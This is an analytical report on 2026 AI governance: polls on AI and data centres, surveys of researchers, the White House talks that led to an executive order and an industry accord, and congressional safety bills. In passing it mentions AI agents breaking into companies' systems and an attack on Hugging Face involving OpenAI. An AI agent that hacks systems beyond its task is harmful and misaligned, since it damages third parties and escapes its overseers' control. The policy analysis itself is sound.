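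Young adults are more negative about AI than older adults but less likely to consider regulating it urgent. In the October poll, 65 per cent of people under 30 said AI was bad for society, compared with 53 per cent of people aged 40 and over. In the Fox News poll in May, voters under 30 were 15 points less likely than those aged 65 and over to consider federal regulation urgent.

### Whom do people trust to make the rules?

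Quinnipiac found that 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Trust in politicians was also low. Labow reports that 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21 per cent the Republicans, and 39 per cent neither. The two-point gap between the parties is within the margin of error. Only 31 per cent approved of Trump's handling of AI.

In the May Fox News poll, 54 per cent of voters gave the technology industry "a great deal" of responsibility for AI regulation, and 51 per cent said the same of the federal government. Respondents could choose both. Some may have meant that companies should answer for what they build, not that they should write the rules. In a July 2023 poll for the AI Policy Institute, 82 per cent did not trust technology executives to regulate AI, while 56 per cent supported a federal agency and 14 per cent opposed one (Axios'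 *Exclusive poll* (2023)).

These answers give more support to independent standards than to any existing institution. They offer little support for an industry-funded regulator unless the public believes someone else controls it. They also give no clear mandate for international negotiation. A Fox News poll found that 51 per cent favoured coordinating AI regulation with other countries and 49 per cent favoured acting alone. Six in ten Democrats chose coordination, while six in ten Republicans chose acting alone. Yet a lasting slowdown probably depends on an agreement with China.

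### Britain, India and South Korea

British opinion looks similar to American opinion. In a January 2025 YouGov poll of 2,344 British adults for the campaign group ControlAI, 87 per cent would support a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release, and 60 per cent would outlaw the development of smarter-than-human AI. In a separate survey, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, two British research bodies, found that 72 per cent of people in the United Kingdom would feel more comfortable with AI if laws governed it, up from 62 per cent two years earlier.

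Concern is lower in some Asian countries, and trust in government is often higher. In *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), the Pew Research Center found that half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 16 per cent of South Koreans. In India, 89 per cent trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44 per cent in the United States. An earlier KPMG study, summarised by Axios, found that 86 per cent of people in China had confidence in government regulation. That figure is harder to interpret because people there may be reluctant to criticise the government to a pollster.

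These surveys predate the attack on Hugging Face and the proposals of autumn 2026. They suggest that an American or British poll is a poor guide to world opinion, but they can't show whether Indians or South Koreans would support a slowdown today.

### What AI researchers want

The largest survey of researchers' views on the pace of AI progress is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). In October 2023 the team wrote to people who had published at six leading AI venues. About 18,500 had working addresses and 2,778 replied, a response rate of 15 per cent. The team asked them what speed of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Respondents were told to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, so they didn't have to worry about a rival continuing alone.

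| Preferred speed | Share of researchers |
|---|---:|
| Much slower | 4.8% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% |
| Current speed | 26.9% |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% |
| Much faster | 15.6% |

About 35 per cent of researchers preferred a slower pace of AI development and 38 per cent a faster one. Three months earlier, 72 per cent of American voters in the AI Policy Institute's poll had preferred to slow AI down, and only 8 per cent to speed it up. About 70 per cent of the researchers still wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, so many evidently thought that more safety work was compatible with the current pace or a faster one.

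The survey had a response rate of 15 per cent. If nothing is known about the researchers who did not reply, the true share wanting a slower pace could be anywhere from 5 to 90 per cent. The real uncertainty is probably much smaller, because either extreme would require all of them to hold the same view. But researchers with strong feelings about AI risk, in either direction, may have been more likely to answer.

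In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. Around 70 per cent opposed halting research on human-level AI until people could fully control it. A halt is a stricter demand than a slowdown, and 475 volunteers are weak evidence about the whole field. Both surveys were done before AI agents broke into companies' systems in 2026, so researchers may since have changed their minds.

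### Why signatures on a letter are not a sample

A letter records only agreement, while a survey records every kind of answer from a defined group of people. The July letter has the signatures of 1,224 employees of frontier companies, but it doesn't show how many of the colleagues who didn't sign disagreed, were undecided, feared for their careers or never saw it.

Signatures therefore show only the minimum level of support. If 12,000 people had been eligible to sign (an invented figure), 1,224 signatures would show that at least 10 per cent were willing to support the text in public. The share who agreed with it could still be anywhere from 10 to 100 per cent. A random sample of 400 employees would estimate that share to within about five percentage points if all of them answered honestly.

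More signatures don't make the letter representative, because signers recruit people they know, and friends at work often think alike. Even if the signers were representative, the letter would show support only for its request, which was for the means to slow down later. An anonymous survey by an outside pollster that reported how many people were invited and how many replied would be much better evidence of what employees want now.

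### What the votes on data centres measure

On 3 November 2026 Americans also voted on ballot measures to limit data centres, where AI runs. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), by a group of survey researchers, reports that 40 of 41 passed. The measures included a 180-day moratorium in Maine. The count is broad, since it also includes a Kansas measure against a type of battery storage.

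Measures can pass 98 per cent of the time even when far fewer than 98 per cent of people agree with them. If support averaged 65 per cent and typically varied by seven or eight points from place to place, nearly every measure would pass. Campaigners also choose places where they expect to win.

Most national polls do show opposition on about that scale:

| Poll in 2026 | Oppose a data centre nearby | Support or accept one |
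|---|---:|---:|
| Reuters/Ipsos, June | 57% | 14% |
| Milltown Partners, July | 34% | 38% |
| Quinnipiac, September | 72% | not reported here |
| CNBC, October | 63% | 13% |

Axios' *New Orleans hits pause on data centers amid AI backlash* (2026) notes that the consultancy Milltown Partners advises leading AI laboratories. Even its poll found that nearly half of respondents supported a temporary ban on building data centres, while 16 per cent opposed one.

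People mostly object to what a data centre would do to their area. In June Reuters (2026) found that 77 per cent of 4,531 respondents worried that AI would make electricity more expensive. In an earlier survey, conducted in August and from the same source as the ballot count, 1,000 adults explained their views in their own words. Of these, 28 per cent mentioned the environment, 15 per cent quality of life, including noise, and 10 per cent utility bills. Only 13 per cent expressed broad distrust of AI or the industry. In a Quinnipiac poll in March, 72 per cent cited electricity costs, according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll finds Americans are increasingly opposed to data center construction* (2026). Respondents to that poll could give several reasons, which helps to explain the large difference.

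Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reports that opposition to local data centre construction rose by 12 points after February and March, to 61 per cent, while broader views of AI stayed stable. If growing fear of superintelligence were driving the opposition, those broader views should have changed too.

A vote against a data centre is good evidence of voters' views on power bills, noise and siting, but we can infer little from it about whether they want companies to wait before using a new model for research. A developer refused in one county can build in another, and many data centres serve existing products. If enough places refused, companies would also have less computing power for frontier training, but the refusals would not require them to test a model before using it.

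## How rules were negotiated at the White House in 2026

In Washington in 2026, a small group of officials and technology executives did most of the work of turning public caution about AI into rules. They met at the White House or phoned the president. Few have described those talks on the record. The main newspaper accounts rely on unnamed sources, and some of the executives dispute those accounts.

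### The order that Trump dropped in May

On 20 May 2026, the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to the Oval Office, where Trump was due to sign an executive order the next afternoon, according to Lawfare's *AI Governance by Phone Call*. Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed officials because it could find and exploit security flaws in software. Under the draft order, companies could voluntarily give the government early access to such models for up to 90 days. Agencies would use the time to look for dangers and prepare defences before hackers got hold of the models.

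Mint's *Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks called Trump*, which summarises a *Washington Post* report, describes weeks of drafting with substantial input from the technology industry. OpenAI's lobbyist, Chris Lehane, broadly supported the draft, while other companies wanted to cut the 90 days to 14, according to The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*. Everyone named in these accounts is an official, a former official or a technology executive.

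Trump cancelled the ceremony a few hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already travelling. He told reporters that he "didn't like" the draft and thought it "could have been a blocker". David Sacks had left his post as AI czar in March, but three officials had briefed him on the order that week. Sacks had indicated he could accept it, though he wanted a shorter access period. Late on Wednesday he began to object, and on Thursday morning he called Trump.

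Sacks argued that companies would feel they had to get clearance whatever the order said, and that reviews could delay even small updates. He also feared that a later administration would use the system against the industry. Officials replied that the draft covered only frontier models and would not bind a later president. The second point is legally correct, but a later president would find it easier to write a stricter order with tests, staff and procedures already in place.

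The evidence that Sacks caused the cancellation is fairly strong. *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, Hindustan Times' reprint of a *Wall Street Journal* report, says that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, told others that Sacks had persuaded Trump in a last-minute call. A senior White House official gave Politico a similar account. The sources are unnamed, but their accounts agree, and the reason Trump gave in public matches Sacks's argument.

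The part Musk and Zuckerberg played is much less certain. Three unnamed people told the *Post* that both men were among those who warned Trump against the order. Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* reports their denials. Musk wrote that Trump spoke to him only after declining to sign, and Meta said the same of Zuckerberg. According to the Greek news site enikos.gr, one of the *Post*'s sources said these calls took place later on Thursday, after Trump had decided to postpone the signing. On that account, Trump told his staff only after the calls that the order could not go ahead. Musk and Zuckerberg may therefore have helped turn the postponement into a rejection of the draft without having caused it to be postponed.

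### What changed by 2 June

Wiles and Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, were unhappy about the cancellation. Bessent worried that AI-led cyberattacks could severely disrupt the banking system. At their urging, Trump signed a slimmer order on 2 June, the *Journal*'s unnamed sources said. But Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, calls the signed text nearly identical to the draft that Politico had published on 22 May. The lobbying firm BGR, in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), found two notable differences.

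| Provision | May draft | Order of 2 June |
|---|---|---|
| Government access before a model goes to other trusted partners | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Consultation with the federal standards institute | Directly with its director | Through the commerce secretary |
| Participation by companies | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Compulsory licensing | Ruled out | Ruled out |

The companies had asked for the period to be cut from 90 days to 14, and it was cut to 30. Sacks had also wanted a shorter period, so pressure from him and the industry is the most likely explanation for the change, although nobody has said on the record who chose 30 days. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, still thought that Sacks had perhaps won a battle over timing but "lost the war", because Trump signed practically the same document.

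A larger change may have come before the May draft. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, recalls that some officials had publicly compared the planned system to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that must approve new medicines before sale. The May draft ruled out any such requirement. If the industry's advice led officials to abandon compulsory approval, that advice mattered far more than the call that preceded the loss of 60 days. But no published draft shows when or why officials gave up the idea.

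Even the original 90 days would not have forced a company to wait. The final text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), makes access voluntary and sets only its maximum length, so a company could offer one day or none. The period also ends when the developer gives the model to selected partners, which may be well before the public release that most news reports described.

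The order applies only to models with advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using a classified test. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify. The order also does not restrict training or a company's internal use of its models, which are the main targets of Amodei's proposals.

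Senator Sanders said the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans", but Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, feared that officials could use such an open-ended order to control many other aspects of AI. Sanders is right that the order imposes almost no duties on paper. But later in June the administration blocked two Anthropic models under export control law, which gave some support to Thierer's and Sacks's fears. A company that knows officials can stop a launch has a strong reason to submit to their review voluntarily.

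### The review framework of 1 August

The June order gave agencies 60 days to work out the details of the voluntary review "with AI developers", and mentioned no other outside group for that task. The agencies finished on 1 August, the day of the deadline. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House then previewed the framework to selected technology companies but did not publish it. According to Semafor, smaller and open-source developers were generally not in those conversations.

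More than 25 organisations from the left and right wrote to the White House asking it to release the text. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy & Technology led the letter, which became public on 8 September. The coalition argued that secrecy entrenches the biggest laboratories while everyone else works without knowing what the text says.

Without the text, outsiders cannot compare the versions before and after the preview, so they cannot tell whether the selected companies changed anything. But those companies gained an advantage even if they changed nothing. A developer that knows how the NSA will classify a model, and what the agencies will ask for, can plan its tests and release date around the review. Other developers have to guess, which is riskier for those who publish model weights because they cannot withdraw a model if they guess wrong.

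The government has a good reason to keep the framework's test questions secret. If it published them, developers could train models to pass the test, and hostile governments could learn which attacks worry American agencies most. It has less reason to hide who makes each decision, how long a review takes or how a company can object, and it could release those details while keeping the test classified. When Stan wrote on 9 September, it had published neither the test nor those details.

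### Hassabis's plan for an industry-funded regulator

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a new body to set safety standards for AI on 14 July, and Amodei supported him, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber. The industry would pay for the body. Hassabis pitched the idea to White House officials over the summer, and many other executives liked it, according to the *Journal* report in Hindustan Times.

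In separate conversations with Trump, Zuckerberg, Huang and Musk questioned who would be chosen to run the proposed body and warned that it could concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Trump did not agree to set it up, which frustrated some of his staff. All of the *Journal*'s sources on this episode are unnamed.

The three men's worry about concentrated power is reasonable, because the largest companies could pay most of the body's budget, lend it most of its experts and propose tests that their own models already pass. But Musk's alternative, in which leading AI companies would check one another's models before release, has the same problem in a worse form. A company could delay a rival's model, or go easy on it in the hope of getting the same treatment. It would also learn exactly how far it was ahead of or behind the rival. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of a race,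 knowing this tempts companies to cut back on safety.

The three executives probably influenced the outcome, because Trump turned down a plan that several of his senior aides and many companies supported. But he had already called fears about AI a hoax and thought a strong president was the only regulation needed, so he might have rejected the plan without hearing from them.

### What FINRA has and the companies' own body lacks

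Hassabis's model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit organisation that supervises American brokerage firms. Federal law generally requires firms to join if they trade securities for the public. FINRA inspects its members, writes rules for them, and can fine, suspend or expel them. Its by-laws give people from outside the industry more board seats than people from member firms.

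The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA. The SEC publishes FINRA's proposed rules for comment and must normally approve them before they take effect. It can also amend FINRA's rules itself, inspect its operations and remove its officers. A firm that FINRA has punished can appeal to the SEC, and then to a federal court. In November 2024, an appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling the brokerage Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the case. The judges thought a private body probably could not hold such power alone.

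OpenAI, Anthropic and Google went ahead with their Standards Authority for Frontier AI without Trump. But the authority, which Austin compares unfavourably with FINRA, doesn't have the legal powers or public supervision that make FINRA work.

| | FINRA | Standards Authority for Frontier AI, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must join? | Most firms that trade securities for the public | Nobody |
| Which public agency approves its rules? | The SEC | None |
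| Which public agency hears appeals? | The SEC | None |
| What legal right does a company lose if it is expelled? | The right to trade for the public | None |

The last row is probably the most important. A brokerage that defies FINRA can lose its business, whereas an AI company that leaves the Standards Authority can keep training and selling models. Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI, whose leaders opposed Hassabis's plan, do not have to join. SEC supervision has also shielded some of the securities industry's joint rules from antitrust claims, but the AI companies have no such protection.

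Even without the power to punish its members, the new authority could help three leading developers learn from one another's mistakes by having them report incidents in the same format, and common tests would make their models easier to compare. It would need that power to enforce a rule that shortened a member's lead by several weeks.

### Donors on both sides

Technology companies and their executives have given generously to Trump and organisations connected with him. The *Journal* report in Hindustan Times gives several examples. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna have given $25 million. Altman has repeatedly attended fundraisers with Trump. Huang has given money for the new White House ballroom, and Meta and other large technology companies have made similar pledges.

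These gifts may explain why executives can reach the president so easily, but they do little to explain whose side he took. OpenAI's lobbyist broadly supported the order that Trump dropped in May, and Altman later supported a coordinated slowdown that Trump rejected. If the size of a gift decided policy, OpenAI should have done better. Its opponents had also given, and they wanted what Trump already preferred. The donations more likely affect who gets a hearing, since a union or university laboratory that cannot give on this scale has less chance to make its case to him in person.

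Sacks also had financial interests in the outcome. His venture firm had to sell some of its AI holdings when he became czar but kept others, and its portfolio includes SpaceX and many AI start-ups. According to the *Journal*'s unnamed sources, some administration officials privately looked into whether he could profit from blocking regulation, but the *Journal* did not report what they found.

### The lunch of 29 September

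Representatives of companies on both sides of the dispute over a slowdown attended a lunch in the East Room of the White House on 29 September. The table seated 34, including Trump. Musk and Huang sat on either side of him, and Amodei sat near the far end, according to The Straits Times' *How seating at Trump’s AI luncheon reveals who has the President’s ear*.

Six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. They were Sundar Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Musk for xAI (now SpaceXAI), Huang for Nvidia and Brockman for OpenAI. Reports have differed over who signed for OpenAI, but *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) and *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* (Hindustan Times) both name Brockman rather than Altman.

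Several guests did not sign, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Lisa Su of the chip designer AMD, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of the software company Palantir. Without Microsoft and Amazon, the signatories are missing two companies that develop their own AI models and also rent computing power to other developers.

### What the companies promised

The one-page accord commits companies that train and deploy frontier models to what it calls four layers of controls and audits. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes them at length. First, a company must monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and make sure the models do not hack other systems. Second, an internal team must check that these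 controls work and that staff fix any problems. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator must assess the same controls. Fourth, a committee of independent directors must receive the reports and see that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. They accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

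Each layer deals with how a company supervises itself. None limits how fast the company trains models or how it uses them internally, and none requires it to send an auditor's findings to the government or the public. The outside auditor is also a weaker check than the embedded evaluators Amodei had asked for, because an audit can be a single visit. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, adds that the text has no penalties or timetable.

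Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it may also have some legal force. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a company that publicly promised outside audits and then skipped them could face a case. The agency would have to show that the promise was specific enough to mislead customers, which is hard when the text doesn't specify how often audits must happen or what they must cover.

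### Who wrote the accord?

Zuckerberg probably did most of the drafting. Semafor reported that the idea came from a conversation he had with Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, at a state dinner for Xi Jinping the week before. Zuckerberg discussed principles with Huang and circulated a draft before the lunch, and Huang helped win over other guests. Semafor got the story from one unnamed source, and two more confirmed it. Stan reports that five people told Politico much the same, and that two of them said Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text. Meta declined to comment to Politico. Outside the White House, Zuckerberg told reporters the accord was "a start".

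The accord's wording also supports this account. It opens by leaving each company to keep its own technology safe and earn its customers' trust, nearly the same argument Zuckerberg had made on 15 September when he opposed an industry-wide slowdown. Amodei's plan also included the outside evaluators, but Zuckerberg had called for more of them too, so their inclusion does not show that Amodei changed the draft. The accord sets no common capability threshold or waiting period and creates no regulator.

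Even so, the result might have been similar if someone else had written the first draft. All six companies had to agree before they could present the accord as the industry's own. If Amodei had written the draft and included a speed limit, Zuckerberg and Huang could have refused to sign. Voluntary agreements tend towards whatever the least willing signatory will accept. Drafting the accord gave Zuckerberg an advantage because he could start with those terms and leave Amodei to choose between signing a weak accord and being the only leader who would not promise safety controls. Nobody has published an earlier draft, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone asked for more.

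### The FTC investigation

The morning after the lunch, news broke that the FTC was investigating possible consumer harm from AI across the industry, including at several companies that had just signed the accord. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, had been at the signing. Austin says Ferguson revealed the investigation himself, while Reuters attributed its confirmation to an FTC official.

Austin sees the accord and the investigation as parts of one bargain. The accord appeared to give companies federal approval to meet and set standards together, which looked like a soft antitrust waiver. The FTC could still take enforcement action against any coordination the administration disliked, such as a slowdown. One FTC official said that America needed to "win this SI race absolutely".

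Axios reported that the FTC investigation began before OpenAI's July disclosure of its part in the attack on Hugging Face. If so, the FTC did not open it in response to the September calls for a slowdown or to the accord. Officials could still use the investigation as a threat, but there is no public evidence that they have.

The investigation could also lead to stronger rules than the accord contains. The FTC often settles cases with consent orders, which typically last 20 years and carry fines for violations. An order requiring a company to test its agents before letting them use the internet would bind that company long after Trump leaves office. But the FTC and the company would negotiate most of the order in private, and the public usually gets to comment only after the two sides have agreed. On 12 October Austin said the investigation was still active.

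### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it. Its other leaders are Ferguson; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, the director of the government's personnel office (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). All four report to Trump and Wiles.

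All four are Trump appointees, and two have other jobs that could conflict with the new one. Ferguson is investigating companies that the Force is supposed to work with. Clayton has to protect secrets as head of intelligence, but an AI czar who wanted public confidence would have to disclose a good deal. Their other jobs could also help, because Ferguson can demand documents from companies and Clayton sees what foreign governments are doing.

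The Force is supposed to hear from more people than were heard in the earlier talks. Trump told it to deal with consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and infrastructure providers as well as industry leaders. These groups can offer evidence, but they do not draft or vote.

The Force may also revive Hassabis's idea. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reported on 8 October that Clayton might let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Clayton chaired the SEC, which supervises FINRA, from 2017 to 2020, so he knows what the companies' Standards Authority is missing. He could not provide most of it himself, because compulsory membership and enforceable penalties would need a law.

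The White House said in a statement in early November that Trump had formally established the Force and had asked his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which Sacks co-chairs, for a report on AI risks. Sacks opposes new regulation. The council's findings could still be right, but a reader will want to see the evidence for them and know whether the council consulted people who disagreed with him.

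### The federal testing centre

The government has its own experts on frontier models, at a small division of the Commerce Department called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its staff test new models, but no company or agency has to act on their findings. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, written in July and using CAISSI's previous name, describes how little influence the staff had on the decision to block Anthropic's models in June. They appear to have tested one of the models a few days beforehand, but the decision resulted from a struggle between Sacks, Wiles, Bessent and several business leaders.

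The White House had already removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, in April, four days after he started. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, where Burns had worked. In June, the administration had also stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models.

On 12 October, The Information reported that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to the science adviser Michael Kratsios and the national cyber director Sean Cairncross. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports that an unnamed White House official attributed the move to trouble coordinating with the Commerce Department. A senior Commerce official said that the commerce secretary had himself invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre six months earlier.

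In ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November, two unnamed former officials said that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre still had no permanent director and was not publishing its research. It receives $10 million a year, less than half of what the Brockmans have given to Trump's causes. The AP puts the centre's funding at about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, while Transformer's July comparison implied about a sixth.

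Critics fear that officials could soften or hide findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that being closer to the president would give the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Both could happen. In June, the centre's experts were independent but decision-makers largely ignored them, so moving closer to those decisions could give their work more influence. But the public could not tell whether officials had followed the experts' advice or overruled it. Publishing the assessments again, with any secret details removed, would do much to settle the matter.

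It is hard to blame the companies for this change. Officials were reportedly responsible, and OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

### The case for small, fast, voluntary talks

The administration's best argument for negotiating this way is speed. The accord took about a week to go from a dinner conversation to six signatures, and agencies designed the review framework in two months. Passing a law takes much longer, and a company may release several new models in that time. Talks with few participants also make it easier to share secrets. Under a confidentiality agreement, a company may let the NSA test an unreleased model that it would never describe at a public hearing.

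Kupor told CNBC on 12 October that developers have to test their products and tell the government when something goes wrong, and that existing law on product liability and corporate responsibility can punish those that fail to do so. He said outside auditors could report to company boards while the government kept the ability to check. "We're not just going to sit around and wait for the companies", he said, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He opposed a broad slowdown because other countries would carry on.

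Voluntary terms have also brought in companies that would have fought a law. Zuckerberg and Huang opposed new regulation throughout September, yet both promised outside audits at the end of the month. If the companies keep their promises, Congress will be able to see which controls work and what they cost.

The year's events weaken the argument about speed. An agreement that a few people can make quickly is easy for a few people to undo, as the officials who prepared the May order found out. Some of them told executives that consensus was hard to build when the industry was divided and chief executives went straight to Trump, according to the *Journal*. The executives complained that policy kept changing. A slower process with a public draft and a deadline for comments would have made Sacks's objections public weeks before the ceremony, when officials still had time to answer them.

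The accord was signed quickly, but the AP reported that by 8 November the administration had not said how it would monitor whether companies were complying. Kupor's promise that the government would check for itself depends on expert staff, and the office with most of that expertise was short of money and had no permanent director.

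## How Congress and the states negotiate AI law

One phone call was probably enough to stop the executive order in May. A bill is harder to stop that way, because it must pass committees and two chambers before it reaches a president or governor, and its opponents can read it during that process. Legislators hear from many more people than the White House did in 2026. But they also meet in private, and companies that can pay lobbyists and fund election campaigns are more likely to be heard.

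### How outsiders reach legislators

Hearings are the most open way to take part in negotiating AI law. A committee picks the witnesses, who answer questions from both parties in public, and it can subpoena anyone who refuses to come.

Closed briefings are more like the White House talks. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, organised nine closed "AI Insight Forums". He later said that the 150 or more experts included civil rights groups, unions and critics of AI as well as the industry, according to KIOS's *Bipartisan group of senators unveil plan to tackle artificial intelligence* (2024). Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, object that the Senate released no full record, so outsiders could not check the executives' claims.

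Hickok and Rotenberg also think the secrecy helped cause the bills that followed to fail. This claim is less convincing, because senators questioned Sam Altman in public in May 2023, and that hearing did not lead to a law either.

Sponsors can also publish a draft bill and ask for comments, which lets outsiders compare it with later versions. Federal law requires lobbyists to report every quarter which bills they worked on and roughly how much money was involved, but not what wording they asked for. A chief executive who phones the president directly usually doesn't report the call.

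### What Democrats can do from January

Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, by Lau and colleagues' count. They would need 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override a veto, but they can investigate without Trump's signature. According to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five frontier companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. From January, those leaders can back such requests with subpoenas.

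Several of the main proposals would make companies answer for what their systems do:

- The AI Kill Switch Act, from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would make developers keep a means of shutting their systems down. The homeland security secretary could order a shutdown in certain catastrophic incidents.
- Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants enforceable federal standards, independent audits before release and compulsory incident reports.
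- The CLAIM Act, a discussion draft by the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, would make developers liable when an AI system causes harm by doing something that would be unlawful for a person. It could cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, where nobody at OpenAI intended the crime.

Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, plans a bill that is closer to a compulsory slowdown. It would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards are in place, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Apart from the superintelligence ban, it is the strictest of these measures and would have the most trouble winning over four Republican senators.

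Congress could avoid a separate vote by attaching AI rules to a bill that has to pass. Lawmakers are trying to add three measures on chip exports to the annual defence bill before the end of 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI support the measures, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, and one would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. A president is reluctant to veto the whole defence bill over one section. But congressional leaders usually settle its final text in private, so this route gives up some of the openness that distinguishes Congress from the White House.

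### One federal bill, three versions

The best-documented federal negotiation began on 4 June 2026, when Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that they asked for comments from workers, researchers, start-ups, frontier companies, civil society and state leaders. They split the draft into parts because a single large bill could have gone to as many as eight House committees. The House Science Committee passed 11 of the parts in July, but Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of them had reached the House floor by mid-September.

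Six members of Congress, three from each party, introduced the safety rules as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. In November Politico reported that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not accepted her changes.

The table compares the June terms given in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) with the July terms in the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office and with the November revision that Lau and colleagues describe.

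| | Draft of 4 June | FRONTIER Act, 23 July | Trahan's revision, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which companies need outside auditors? | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Frontier developers with over $50 million in revenue that spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years | No change reported |
| How often? | Every six months | Every year, with continuing assessment of the very largest | Adds audits of recursive self-improvement |
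| Which state laws would it override? | Laws on how companies develop models, for three years | Laws on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | Only laws weaker than the federal one |

In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), the announcement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Democratic co-sponsor Scott Peters credits researchers, experts and civil society advocates with improving the June draft. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed the idea of licensed private verifiers for AI, also thanked the sponsors for taking suggestions. Neither links any specific change to a specific group, but the sponsors did narrow the override of state laws between June and July, after unions and consumer groups had attacked it.

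An odd gap in the July bill would exempt a company with almost no sales from the yearly audit, no matter how much it spent, even if it used a powerful model internally to build the next one. The company would still have to report critical safety incidents, but the wider duty to report catastrophic risks from internal use would apply only to larger companies.

The bill also authorises a new official in the Commerce Department to raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, but the summary mentions no power to lower them. The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. If that threshold can only rise, the bill will miss increasingly capable models as training becomes more efficient.

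The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. This power is for emergencies and would not pace development, since a company whose safeguards were merely falling behind could continue. Fathom wants officials to be able to act earlier. Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that after the Hugging Face attack, Suhas Subramanyam, another Democratic co-sponsor, asked for new language on containing AI systems.

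Any bill that has not passed will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January, so the sponsors will probably have to start again. They are not obliged to start from the version they agreed on in July.

### Anthropic's own bill

Anthropic has moved from giving evidence to drafting legislation. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (Baker Botts, 5 November 2026) describes a bill that the company privately shared with members of Congress. The bill resembles the FRONTIER Act in several places. Both define the most serious risks partly by a threshold of more than $1 billion in damage or about 50 people killed or seriously injured, and both give outside evaluators 72 hours to report an imminent danger. The June discussion draft already had nearly the same damage figures, and much of this language comes from California law, so the overlap doesn't show who copied whom.

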